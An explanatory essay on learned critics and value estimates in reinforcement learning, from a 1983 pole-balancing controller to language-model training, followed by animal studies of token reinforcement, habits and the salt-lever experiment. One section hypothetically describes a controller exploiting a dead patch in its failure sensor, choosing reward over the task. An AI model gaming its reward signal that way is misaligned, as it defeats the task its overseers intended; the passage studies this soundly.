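# Learned critics and value heads as an internal estimate of reward

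## Reward, value and the critic in a pole-balancing controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system receives a reward, a number that rates what happens. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a walking robot might receive a small reward for each step forward. The policy, or actor, is the part of the system that chooses actions. Reward alone can train a policy, but it often arrives late and rarely, so many systems also train a critic to predict how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions help train the policy, and in some systems they also help choose actions.

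Reward usually comes from outside the system it trains, for example from a referee's verdict, a sensor or a program that marks answers. A critic puts a running estimate of future reward inside the system, sometimes in the same network that picks the actions. This estimate might make reward a goal of the system, whereas a number computed elsewhere and used only to adjust the system's weights would not. Or it might be a bookkeeping device that doesn't affect what the system pursues. The answer depends on what the critic computes and where its output goes. One early pole-balancing controller is small enough to write out in full.

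### The pole and the cart

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, described a system that learns to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a short track. At each time step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It receives four measurements (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and has no model of the physics. The reward is -1 when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart reaches the end of the track, and 0 otherwise.

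The -1 gives the controller very little to learn from, because a fall usually follows a long run of pushes, most of them harmless, and the signal doesn't indicate which push caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. An older program for the same task, BOXES by Michie and Chambers, divided the possible measurements into 162 regions, or boxes. For each box, it stored which way to push and the time between entering the box and the next failure. BOXES learned only when the pole fell, so its learning slowed as its balancing improved. In *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, Politis and Licata (1983) pointed out this weakness. They rebuilt the newer controller at a Michigan research institute, hoping to use it to focus radar images, and their report gives the equations for both of its parts.

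The actor and the critic receive the same input, a list of 162 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the current box. The actor has one adjustable weight per box. It adds random noise to the current box's weight and pushes the cart one way if the sum is negative and the other way otherwise. It also keeps an eligibility for each box, a fading record of how recently the cart and pole passed through that box and which push followed. After each step, every weight changes by a learning rate times an internal signal times the box's eligibility. A positive signal shifts the weight toward the recent push, and a negative one shifts it away.

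The critic supplies the internal signal. It too has one weight per box, and the weight of the current box is its estimate, $V(s)$, of the reward still to come from there. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward that follows the push made at that step. The signal is then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The temporal-difference (TD) error $\delta_t$ is the reward received plus the discounted new estimate, minus the previous estimate. The critic sends $\delta_t$ to the actor and also trains on it, raising its own weights for recently visited boxes when $\delta_t$ is positive and lowering them when it is negative.

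### From one -1 to a signal at every step

All the estimates start at 0, so the actor receives no learning signal until the first fall. The fall produces $\delta = -1$, and the boxes visited just before it acquire negative estimates. On the next attempt, moving into one of those boxes from a box whose estimate is still 0 produces a negative signal before the pole falls. That signal lowers the earlier box's estimate too, and over many attempts negative estimates spread backwards from the fall to the situations that lead to it.

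Some numbers show what happens midway through training, with $\gamma = 0.95$. Suppose the pole begins to lean and the estimate drops from -0.2 to -0.6. The reward at that step is 0, and the TD error is

$$0 + 0.95 \times (-0.6) - (-0.2) = -0.37.$$

The actor becomes less likely to repeat the push that led there, although nothing bad has yet happened. If the pole falls on the next step, the attempt is over and no further reward remains to predict, so the new estimate counts as 0:

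$$-1 + 0.95 \times 0 - (-0.6) = -0.40.$$

The signal at the fall is now -0.4, compared with -1 at the first fall, because the critic had already assigned part of the loss to earlier steps. If the controller had steadied the pole and brought the estimate from -0.6 back to -0.2, the signal would have been +0.41. The outside reward is never above zero in this task, so the frequent positive signals the actor receives all come from the critic.

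When the pole moves steadily towards a fall that the critic already predicts, the TD error is zero. For example, if the prediction goes from -0.57 to -0.60 with no reward and a discount factor of 0.95, there is no error because 0.95 times -0.60 is -0.57. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) derives the learning rule from the condition that correct predictions at neighbouring steps must satisfy $V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The TD error is the right side minus the left. Barto explains that a later estimate can be used to correct an earlier one because it includes one more piece of real data, the reward just received. Under fairly general conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values.

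In the same paper, Barto divides the actor's signal into two parts. The first, $r_t$, comes from what he calls a fixed critic, which in an animal would be the reinforcing effect built in by evolution. The second, $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, comes from the adaptive critic. Barto identifies this part with secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus strengthens behaviour because it was previously paired with an innate reward. Writers now mostly use "critic" for the learned part and call the output of the fixed part reward.

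Politis and Licata rebuilt the controller and found an error in the Massachusetts program. Once they had corrected it, the controller could not learn, because the pole reached its limit within a single sampling interval. It did learn after they lengthened the pole from 0.25 metres to 10. In a typical run, it passed 10,000 steps without a failure on its 28th attempt, having visited only 78 of the 162 boxes, and settled into a cycle through a small number of them. It failed to learn when it took measurements only every 0.2 seconds. A ten-metre pole falls slowly, so the successful runs confirm the learning rule on an easier problem than the one its designers set.

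### What the estimate is an estimate of

Three quantities are easy to run together here. Reward is the number that arrives at each step. Return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with discounting $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Value is the expected return from a situation, given how the system now behaves:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l r_{t+l} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right],$$

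with the policy $\pi$ choosing every action. A critic is a learned approximation to $V^\pi$. In the pole task the conversion is simple. If the controller is going to fail on its $K$th push from now, the return is $-0.95^{K-1}$. An estimate of -0.2 therefore corresponds to a fall about 32 steps ahead and -0.6 to one about 11 steps ahead, which is why an immediate fall from -0.6 still produces a sizeable error.

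The critic estimates the future reward that follows from a box under the actor's current policy. Nearly every box has the same immediate reward, 0, but the boxes differ widely in value. A box's value also changes as the actor learns. When the pole leans slightly to the right and the actor still pushes the wrong way, the pole falls within a few steps, so the value of that box is close to -1. Once the actor has learned to catch the lean, the value of the same box is close to 0. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, therefore includes the policy in the symbol for value and refers to the value function for a policy. Barto likewise defines prediction for a fixed policy, while admitting that the whole purpose is to change the policy. In practice, the policy keeps changing as the critic learns, so the critic's estimates always lag somewhat behind the actor's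 behaviour.

The difference between reward and value also determines which part of a larger system is the critic. In much language-model training, a separate network called the reward model scores finished answers. Its output is the reward, so it corresponds to the pole's failure sensor, though people sometimes mistake it for a critic because it is learned and produces an evaluation. A critic in the same system would predict the reward model's score before the answer was complete.

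These definitions allow the critic to be separate from the actor or to share a network with it. In the 1983 controller, the actor and critic have separate weights and share only their input and the TD error. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained simulated robots to run and stand up using one neural network for the policy and another for the value function, each with more than 10,000 parameters. In other designs, the policy and critic share most of the layers of a single network.

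### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

The 1983 actor rule multiplies a number that rates what followed by a record of which action came before. Modern methods keep that structure and derive it from a formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise expected total reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

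Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $G_t$ is the return that followed it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the bracket determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is an expected return subtracted from the actual one.

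One might worry that subtracting something from the reward changes what the policy learns to do. On average it changes nothing, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The proof takes one line. For a fixed situation $s$, the baseline's contribution to the expected update has size

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

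In the first step, the probabilities cancel because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The rest follows because $b(s)$ comes outside the sum and the action probabilities always add up to 1.

Subtracting a baseline from the return can reduce the noise in policy updates without changing their average. Suppose a policy with a single parameter chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the log-probability gradient is +0.5 for the first and -0.5 for the second. The first action brings a return of 12 and the second a return of 10. With no baseline, the update is +6 when the policy tries the first action and -5 when it tries the second. The average update of +0.5 favors the better action, but individual updates vary so much that learning needs many samples. With a baseline of 11, the update is +0.5 whichever action the policy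 tries.

The 11 in that example is the value of the situation, which is the usual baseline and close to the best one. The advantage of an action is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of the situation. Training on advantages makes actions that turn out better than usual more probable and those that turn out worse less probable.

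Current language models are trained with nearly the same formula. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) states it with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-training method, estimates the baseline with a learned critic about as large as the language model itself, whereas Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Choi and colleagues read a value estimate from the model's internal activity, including activity during the response. A baseline taken from the same response would not be independent of it, as the formula requires, so they draw two independent responses to each prompt and subtract from each one's reward the estimate read from the other.

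### Bootstrapping and the bias it brings

When a critic serves only as a baseline, even large errors leave more noise in the policy updates without misdirecting them on average. Many methods also use the critic to estimate part of the return. The full return $G_t$ is noisy, because it depends on every later action and chance event, and it is unavailable until the attempt ends. The TD error avoids both problems by replacing the rewards after the next step with the estimate $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Using later value estimates in place of observed rewards is called bootstrapping, and some textbooks reserve the word "critic" for value estimates used this way.

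To see what bootstrapping costs, write the learned estimate as the true value plus an error, $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + \varepsilon(s)$. The expected TD error after action $a$ in situation $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t \mid s, a] = A^\pi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(s_{t+1}) \mid s, a] - \varepsilon(s).$$

The last term depends only on the situation, so it drops out of the average update by the baseline proof. The middle term remains, because different actions lead to different next situations and the critic may be more wrong about some than about others. If two pushes lead to boxes of equal true value, -0.5, but the critic rates the boxes at -0.3 and -0.7, the TD error favours the first push by 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 even though the pushes are equally good. More data will not average this error away while the critic stays the same. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the more dangerous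 of the two defects because, even with unlimited samples, it can keep an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even locally the best.

Their remedy is a dial between the two extremes. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the present and later TD errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

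At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is just the current TD error, which has low noise but is fully exposed to the critic's mistakes. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. In the pole's last two steps, the TD errors were -0.37 and -0.40. With $\lambda = 0$, the push that let the pole lean gets an advantage estimate of -0.37. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets $-0.37 + 0.95 \times (-0.40) = -0.75$. This equals the return from that step, -0.95, minus the starting value estimate of -0.2, because the intermediate estimate of -0.6 cancels. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the result is about -0.71. If the aim is to maximise undiscounted reward, the discount factor introduces bias however accurate the critic is, while $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only where the critic is wrong. In Schulman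 and colleagues' experiments, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

The TD error can also be read as a shaped reward. It equals the original reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the critic's estimate. A known theorem holds that adding a term of this form, for any function $\Phi$ of the situation, leaves every action's advantage unchanged, so the same policies remain best for the discounted sum of rewards. Later steps therefore offset the positive signals that the pole-balancer receives for its recoveries.

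With $\lambda = 1$, a policy receives the same average update with or without a critic. If a critic changes what a system comes to pursue, it must do so in some other way. The critic's errors could affect the policy through bootstrapping. A shared trunk could give the layers that choose actions information about value, or the system could consult the estimate when it acts. Less noisy training might also lead to a different one of several policies that earn similar reward. In the 1983 controller, only bootstrapping errors and less noisy training could have this effect. Its actor cannot read the critic's estimate, and removing the critic after training would not change any of its pushes.

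### Scoring well and seeking reward

If training goes well, a system trained on reward will score well on it, whether it is a thermostat-like controller or a system that schemes to raise its score. We therefore can't tell the two apart by a high score. Reward-seeking here means choosing reward over the task when the two conflict.

On an ordinary track, seeking reward and doing the task lead to the same behavior, because keeping the pole up and avoiding the -1 require the same pushes. Suppose the failure sensor has a dead patch near one end, where the pole can drop without producing a -1. Even a good controller drops the pole now and then, so parking the cart on the dead patch with the pole lying flat brings a slightly better return than balancing does. A controller that heads for the patch and lets the pole drop has chosen reward over the task, though its record on the rest of the track could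 be identical to that of a controller that keeps balancing.

How the system came to its choice also matters. A controller that had wandered onto the dead patch many times during training would go there because the learning rule had strengthened the pushes that led to it, as it would any habit. Behaviour at a divergence that training never covered is better evidence, and so is a change in behaviour when the system receives new information about where reward comes from. The pole-balancer could not show either, because its only input is the number of the current box, which doesn't indicate whether the sensor is working.

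### Five questions for each system

The same five questions apply to any system that learns from reward, with or without a critic, and the answers are simplest for the pole-balancer.

1. **Where is reward computed?** In the pole-balancer, a failure sensor and a fixed rule produce it, and no push can alter the rule. By a common convention reward counts as external to the agent for that reason, even when the machinery that computes it lies inside the same body. The convention is not universal: Murphy draws an agent that works out its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The physical location of the computation therefore matters less than whether the system's actions or its learning can change the result.

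2. **What does the learned estimate predict?** Here it is the discounted sum of future failures under the actor's present habits. Elsewhere it may be the chance of winning a game, or the score that a finished answer will get.

3. **What uses the estimate during learning?** The actor and the critic both do, through the TD error, at every step of every attempt.

4. **What uses the estimate during action?** In this controller, nothing does. The actor compares its own weight, plus noise, with zero.

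5. **What does the system pursue when estimate and reward come apart?** Suppose someone pins the critic's estimate for one box at 0, although the pole always falls on the next step from there. A push into that box from one rated -0.6 produces a TD error of +0.6, and the fall then produces -1. If the actor learned from the first signal alone, it would learn to steer towards the false estimate. If the earlier push also bore the full discounted weight of the fall, its total would be 0.6 - 0.95 = -0.35, and the actor would learn to avoid the box. The 1983 actor's eligibility record fades by degrees, which puts it between those two cases, and how quickly the record fades decides whether the estimate or the reward wins.

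## Tokens, salt and learned value in animals

Psychologists can't read a chimpanzee's learned values directly, as they could the 162 numbers that make up the pole-balancer's critic, so they infer them from what the animal approaches, chooses and works for. In the 1930s, they began using poker chips to do this.

### Chimpanzees that worked for chips

John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale's primate laboratories, taught six young chimpanzees to use a vending machine that delivered one grape for each white chip. *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936) reports the work, and a popular account in Natural History, *Payday for Primates* (1947), describes each animal. At first the chips interested the chimpanzees less than toys did. Wolfe also scattered brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced nothing. The chimpanzees initially grabbed both chips and slugs, but within a few days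 they could all tell them apart. Three females who shared a cage stole chips from one another and left the slugs on the floor.

Picking up a chip takes little effort, so Wolfe added a machine with a weighted handle. At first each lift gave a grape, and later it gave a chip that the animal could spend after working. The chimpanzees worked for chips as readily as for grapes and lifted very heavy weights to get them. They did no work when the machine held slugs, so they were not lifting the handle for fun or to collect small discs. Some tolerated a delay between earning and spending better than others. Velt stopped working if he had to hold his chips for an hour, while Moos and Bimba kept earning chips that they could not spend until the next day.

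In one ten-minute session, Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips before the session, he lifted it only 13 times. Repeated tests gave similar results, and Moos almost always made at least 100 lifts when he started with no chips. He had not eaten the grapes he could get for the 30 chips, so a full stomach doesn't explain the drop. A single stored value for "chip" doesn't explain it either. A critic could reproduce the result if its input included the size of the pile, because it could then learn that one more chip adds little to a large pile. These figures come from a magazine's account of one animal, so they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

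In *Food-Tokens as Incentives for Learning by Chimpanzees* (1937), John Cowles tested whether tokens could both motivate chimpanzees and teach them. In one task, the chimpanzees had to learn which of several boxes to choose. They earned a token for each correct choice but could exchange tokens for food only after collecting a batch. They learned nearly as well as with immediate food, and better than with tokens they couldn't exchange. The tokens acted roughly like the pole-balancer's critic, supplying a signal soon after the choice when the reward came late.

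### A reinforcer with no food behind it

Food eventually followed in all these experiments, so the chimpanzees may have been working for the grape and treating the chip as a step toward it. A stricter test for a secondary reinforcer (also called a conditioned reinforcer) is to pair a stimulus with food, stop the food, and then see whether the animal learns a new action that produces only the stimulus. B. F. Skinner described a version of this test in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). His rats had learned that the click of a food dispenser meant a pellet. When pressing a lever produced the click but no pellet, the rats learned to press and then gradually gave up. Effects of this kind usually fade within a few sessions. The test also needs a comparison stimulus that has never been paired with food, because rats will press a lever for a while just to make something happen.

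Researchers on motivation still rely on this test. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that an animal "wants" a cue. The animal works for the cue alone, the cue attracts the animal, and the cue spurs extra effort to get the reward itself.

The TD error accounts for both the learning and the fading. Suppose the click has a stored value of 1, the situation before each press keeps a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and there is no discounting. The first press produces the click and a TD error of +1, which strengthens pressing. No pellet follows, so the click's value falls by a fifth to 0.8. The next press produces an error of +0.8, the one after that +0.64, and the tenth only +0.13. Over an endless session these positive errors would add up to 5, so the click can strengthen pressing only by a limited amount.

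A learner that waited for the full return would get no reinforcement from the click, because the drop in predicted reward after each click cancels the earlier rise. Skinner's result is therefore fair evidence that animals learn from predictions of reward, as a learner with a bootstrapping critic can. It doesn't show that the prediction is stored as a number, because a rat that pictured a pellet whenever it heard the click would also press until it found out that no pellets were coming.

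Second-order conditioning adds another step between the stimulus and the food. An experimenter pairs a bell with food, then pairs a light with the bell without giving food, then presents the light alone. If the animal responds to the light, it has learned from the bell's learned association with food, since the light never came with food. Honeybees are capable of second-order conditioning. The same thing happens in the pole-balancer when a box gets a negative estimate because it leads to another box that already has one.

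Psychologists disagree about whether the light gains a value of its own or only reminds the animal of the bell, and through the bell, of the food. To test this, experimenters train the light, then present the bell repeatedly without food until the animal stops responding to the bell. The animal should still respond to the light if the light has its own value, but not if the response depends on the bell. In *Associations in Second-Order Conditioning and Sensory Preconditioning* (1972), Rizley and Rescorla reported that the response to the second stimulus survived in rats trained with electric shock. Debiec and colleagues (2006), also studying fear, found that it weakened, although removing the response to the second stimulus left the response to the first intact. Animals seem able to learn in either way, depending on the procedure.

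### How much a signal is worth

If learned value works like a critic's estimate, a signal should strengthen behaviour according to how much it improves the outlook. Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction hypothesis, which dates from 1969, expresses this in terms of time. In the usual experiment a pigeon can peck at either of two keys. After a while, pecking one of them turns on a signal, and food arrives after a further wait that depends on which signal came on. Let $T$ be the average time to food from the start of the choice, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the waits that remain once signal A or B appears. The predicted share of pecks on key A is

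$$\frac{T - t_A}{(T - t_A) + (T - t_B)}.$$

Suppose food is on average 50 seconds away at the start, signal A leaves 10 seconds to wait and signal B leaves 30. Signal A cuts the expected delay by 40 seconds and signal B by 20, so the bird should give key A 40/(40 + 20), or 67%, of its pecks. If the choice period were longer, so that food was on average 110 seconds away at the start, the cuts would be 100 and 80 seconds and the share would fall to 56%. The share would fall even though the waits after the signals stayed the same, because it depends on how much each signal reduces the expected delay.

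Fantino's first version predicted that animals would choose both keys equally whenever the two signals were followed by the same wait for food, even if one key produced its signal far more often. Squires and Fantino corrected this in 1971 by including the rate at which each key led to food.

A critic produces a similar result in the 50-second example. With a discount of 2% per second, food worth 1 has a value of about 0.36 at 50 seconds, 0.55 at 30 and 0.82 at 10. Signal A therefore raises the estimate by about 0.45 and signal B by about 0.18. If the bird divided its pecks in proportion to those rises, key A would get 71% of them. The two theories differ, but in both a signal's effect depends on how much it changes what the animal expects, so the animal learns nothing from a signal that only confirms its expectation.

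### Tokens for food, water or either

Wolfe also gave chimpanzees a choice between chips that bought peanuts and chips that bought water. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) recount in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* that he deprived three animals of food or water for 16 hours at a time, switching between the two every two days. All three generally preferred the chips that bought what they lacked. Another kind of chip bought a piggyback ride home. A chimpanzee called Bula was buying grapes when an experimenter put a white rat down beside her. She grabbed one of these chips, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back.

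Wolfe's chimpanzees had repeated experience of both hunger and thirst, so a critic that received the body's state as an input could have learned one value for a water chip during thirst and another during hunger. Their choices therefore don't show that they worked out what each chip was good for at the moment of choice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test animals in a bodily state they have never been in before.

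DeFulio and colleagues later tested pigeons with tokens that had more than one use. The tokens were small lamps that the pigeons lit by pecking and could later exchange for food, water or, with white lamps, either one. Thirsty pigeons earned more white tokens than single-use tokens. When one kind took more pecks to earn, the birds earned less of it, and they substituted white tokens and single-use tokens for each other. Skinner had predicted in 1953 that reinforcers with several uses would be stronger, because an animal nearly always needs at least one of the things they stand for. Earlier experiments had found only weak and passing effects, probably because they used a brief stimulus that ended before food arrived. A token stays until the animal exchanges it, so every exchange renews its link with food. This may also be why chips keep working for months, while Skinner's click soon stopped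 working.

A token that buys either food or water comes close to putting both on a single scale, as a critic's estimate does, but animals are not very consistent on that scale. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, describe ten capuchin monkeys that had learned to exchange one kind of token for three food items and another kind for one. Given a choice between a single three-item token and up to five one-item tokens, four monkeys took whichever option brought more food. Four others kept choosing the three-item token even against four or five one-item tokens, and the last two chose the option with more tokens even when it bought less food. In a similar test, two of four chimpanzees sometimes added up the smaller tokens correctly and no capuchin did. Monkeys with a single accurate estimate of future food for each option would not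 have made these mistakes. They seem more likely to have followed simple rules, such as "take the better token" or "take more tokens".

### Pigs that would not let go of their coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported cases in which a token interfered with getting the food it was supposed to bring. They taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a container for food. With one coin the raccoon did reasonably well, though it was slow to let go. With two coins it spent seconds and sometimes minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the container, as raccoons do with food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", eagerly at first but more slowly over the following weeks. They dropped a coin, pushed it along the ground with their snouts,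 tossed it in the air and dropped it again. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and it was not getting enough to eat.

The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour, in this case the way the species handles food. Pairing the coin with food led the animals to root at the coin or wash it, even when they lost food by doing so. Ordinary forgetting does not explain this, because the animals were hungry and the behaviour got worse with more training. Nor does it quite fit to say that the animals valued the token above the food, since a pig that simply wanted coins would have had no reason to toss them about.

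Later experiments found the same problem with simpler responses, as animals can keep approaching or pecking a signal for food even when doing so cancels the food. Psychologists call these responses Pavlovian because the cue triggers them regardless of their consequences, unlike instrumental responses, which an animal learns because of what they bring. A value head, a small output layer that turns a neural network's internal activity into one value estimate, can give a wrong estimate of future reward, but a high estimate doesn't come with built-in responses such as chewing, washing or rooting.

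### Habits and current wishes

An animal that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food or because past reward strengthened the action, as in the pole-balancer's actor. Outcome-devaluation experiments separate these possibilities by making the food unpleasant while the animal has no access to the lever. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press for one kind of food while another kind arrived regardless of what the rats did. They then made one of the foods unpleasant by following it with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again with no food.

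The test works because pressing produces no food in the last stage. If it still produced the spoiled pellets, the rats would taste them, and any learning rule would eventually reduce pressing. Without pellets, pressing can drop only if the rats combine two things they already know, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now unpleasant. The experimenters spoiled the lever food for some rats and the free food for others, and the rats with spoiled lever food pressed less. So after moderate training, rats pressed at least partly for the outcome.

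In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams found that rats given much more training kept pressing the lever after the devaluation, even though they would not eat the pellets it used to deliver. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit and no longer depended on wanting the food. This change is harder to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it with extended training.

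Researchers describe the two kinds of control as model-free and model-based. Model-free control, which TD learning produces, uses cached values and action tendencies that past rewards have built up. Model-based control uses knowledge of what leads to what to work out an action's value when it is needed. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a cached value is available immediately but doesn't specify which reward it stands for, and changes only with new experience. Model-based control uses experience more efficiently, but the number of possible futures it must consider grows quickly. A brain might therefore keep both and rely on whichever is less uncertain.

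### The salt lever

Devaluation experiments usually let the animal taste the food and fall ill before the test, so it has at least one bad experience of the food to draw on. A salt experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave the animals no experience of the salt's new value before the test. It also put them in a new bodily state, which Wolfe's tests did not do.

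The rats had tubes implanted in their mouths. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the tube then delivered a squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall was paired with sugar water, and a third lever with nothing. Touching the levers had no effect on the squirts. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

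Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the levers appeared again, but without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

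A cached value could not have led the rats to approach the salt lever before they tasted salt again. Suppose the lever has a stored value of -1, the salty taste is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The stored value can change only when the rat tastes salt again. It would rise to -0.6, -0.28 and -0.02 over the first three tastes and become positive at the fourth.

Later that day the squirts resumed, and the rats responded to the salty water with about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any previous day. Their interest in the lever did not rise any further, which suggests that they had nothing more to learn from the pleasant taste. Some days later, once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less. This drop is also a problem for cached values, because the rats' latest experience of the strong solution had been pleasant, so a running average of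 past tastes should have risen.

To check whether the lever attracted the rats only because the salt shortage agitated them, Robinson and Berridge examined a marker of nerve-cell activity in other rats that had gone through the same procedure. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and helps make cues momentarily attractive, the marker rose by about 1,700% when the salt lever and the shortage were combined. The shortage alone produced much smaller increases in fewer places. In an earlier experiment, described by Dayan and Berridge, the salt cue was a sound, which the rats could not approach. Firing in a connected region was again stronger only when the cue and the shortage coincided, so the response was not just a by-product of running to the lever.

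According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the idea that bodily need acts directly on cues goes back to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s. He proposed that hunger makes signals of food more attractive, just as it makes food taste better. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues turned this into a model in which the body's current state changes a cue's value at the moment the animal meets it. They cite salt-deprived rats that drank a bitter or sour liquid because it had once been mixed with salt. The liquid no longer contained any salt, and the rats had never tasted salt while deprived of it.

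### Can a stored estimate be rescued?

The simplest reply from defenders of stored values is that need scales a stored value up or down. That could explain why hunger makes a food cue more attractive, but it can't explain the salt lever. The rats went from avoiding the lever to approaching it, and multiplying a negative value by a positive factor can't make it positive.

Another reply gives the critic the body's state as an input. This works for Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees, which had been thirsty before. For the salt-starved rats, the critic would have to extrapolate to a state it had no training data on. It might happen to generalise correctly, but nothing in TD learning ensures that it will rate the salt lever higher in this new state without changing its rating of the sugar lever.

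A more promising reply changes what the animal is assumed to store. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* treats the salt result as a learned association whose effect depends on the body's current state. In a simple version, the rat learns that the lever predicts one unit of salt, and the state of its body separately determines what that unit is worth. At normal salt levels the unit might be worth -1, which gives the lever a value of -1. During a shortage both values become +1 without the rat tasting salt again, and they fall when its salt level recovers. This fits the behaviour well, but it replaces the single number for expected reward that a standard critic stores with a prediction of which outcome is coming.

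Dayan and Berridge reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that the rats were using a kind of model-based prediction, in which the lever brought salt specifically to mind and the brain evaluated it afresh. But the rats remembered strong salt only as nasty, so memory alone could not have made it attractive. Some innate mechanism must supply salt's new value before the rats have experienced it. Dayan and Berridge add that instrumental actions may be less flexible than approach to a cue, and that the animal may need to taste the outcome in its new state before the action's value changes.

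### Is there a critic in the brain?

The brain may still contain a critic as one part among others, and there is direct evidence for something like one. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that the firing of dopamine neurons behaves much like a TD error. The neurons fire when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice doesn't arrive, their firing drops.

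In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, O'Doherty and colleagues (2004) looked for the actor and critic separately. They scanned people's brains during a task in which choices affected reward and a matched task in which rewards simply followed cues. Activity in the lower part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, tracked prediction errors in both tasks. Activity in the upper part did so mainly when people were choosing. This would be expected if the lower part helped predict reward and the upper part helped select actions, as in the actor-critic arrangement that Barto had already mapped onto these circuits. The match is suggestive, but a scanner measures blood flow, and a correlation with prediction error doesn't show that a region stores the predictions or that the actor learns from them.

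Two papers from 2021 argue that neuroscientists have been too quick to conclude that the brain computes values. In *Value-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon point out that a system can adjust its policy directly from reward without learning what any action is worth, and that such models explain some behavioural and neural findings more simply than models that compare values. Hayden and Niv go further in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, where they argue that the many neurons whose activity changes with an option's apparent value may be tracking something that varies with value, such as attention or the upcoming action. They suggest that the brain may not, by default, compare options on a common scale. The capuchins that always took the bigger token, whatever the totals, fit that suggestion fairly well.

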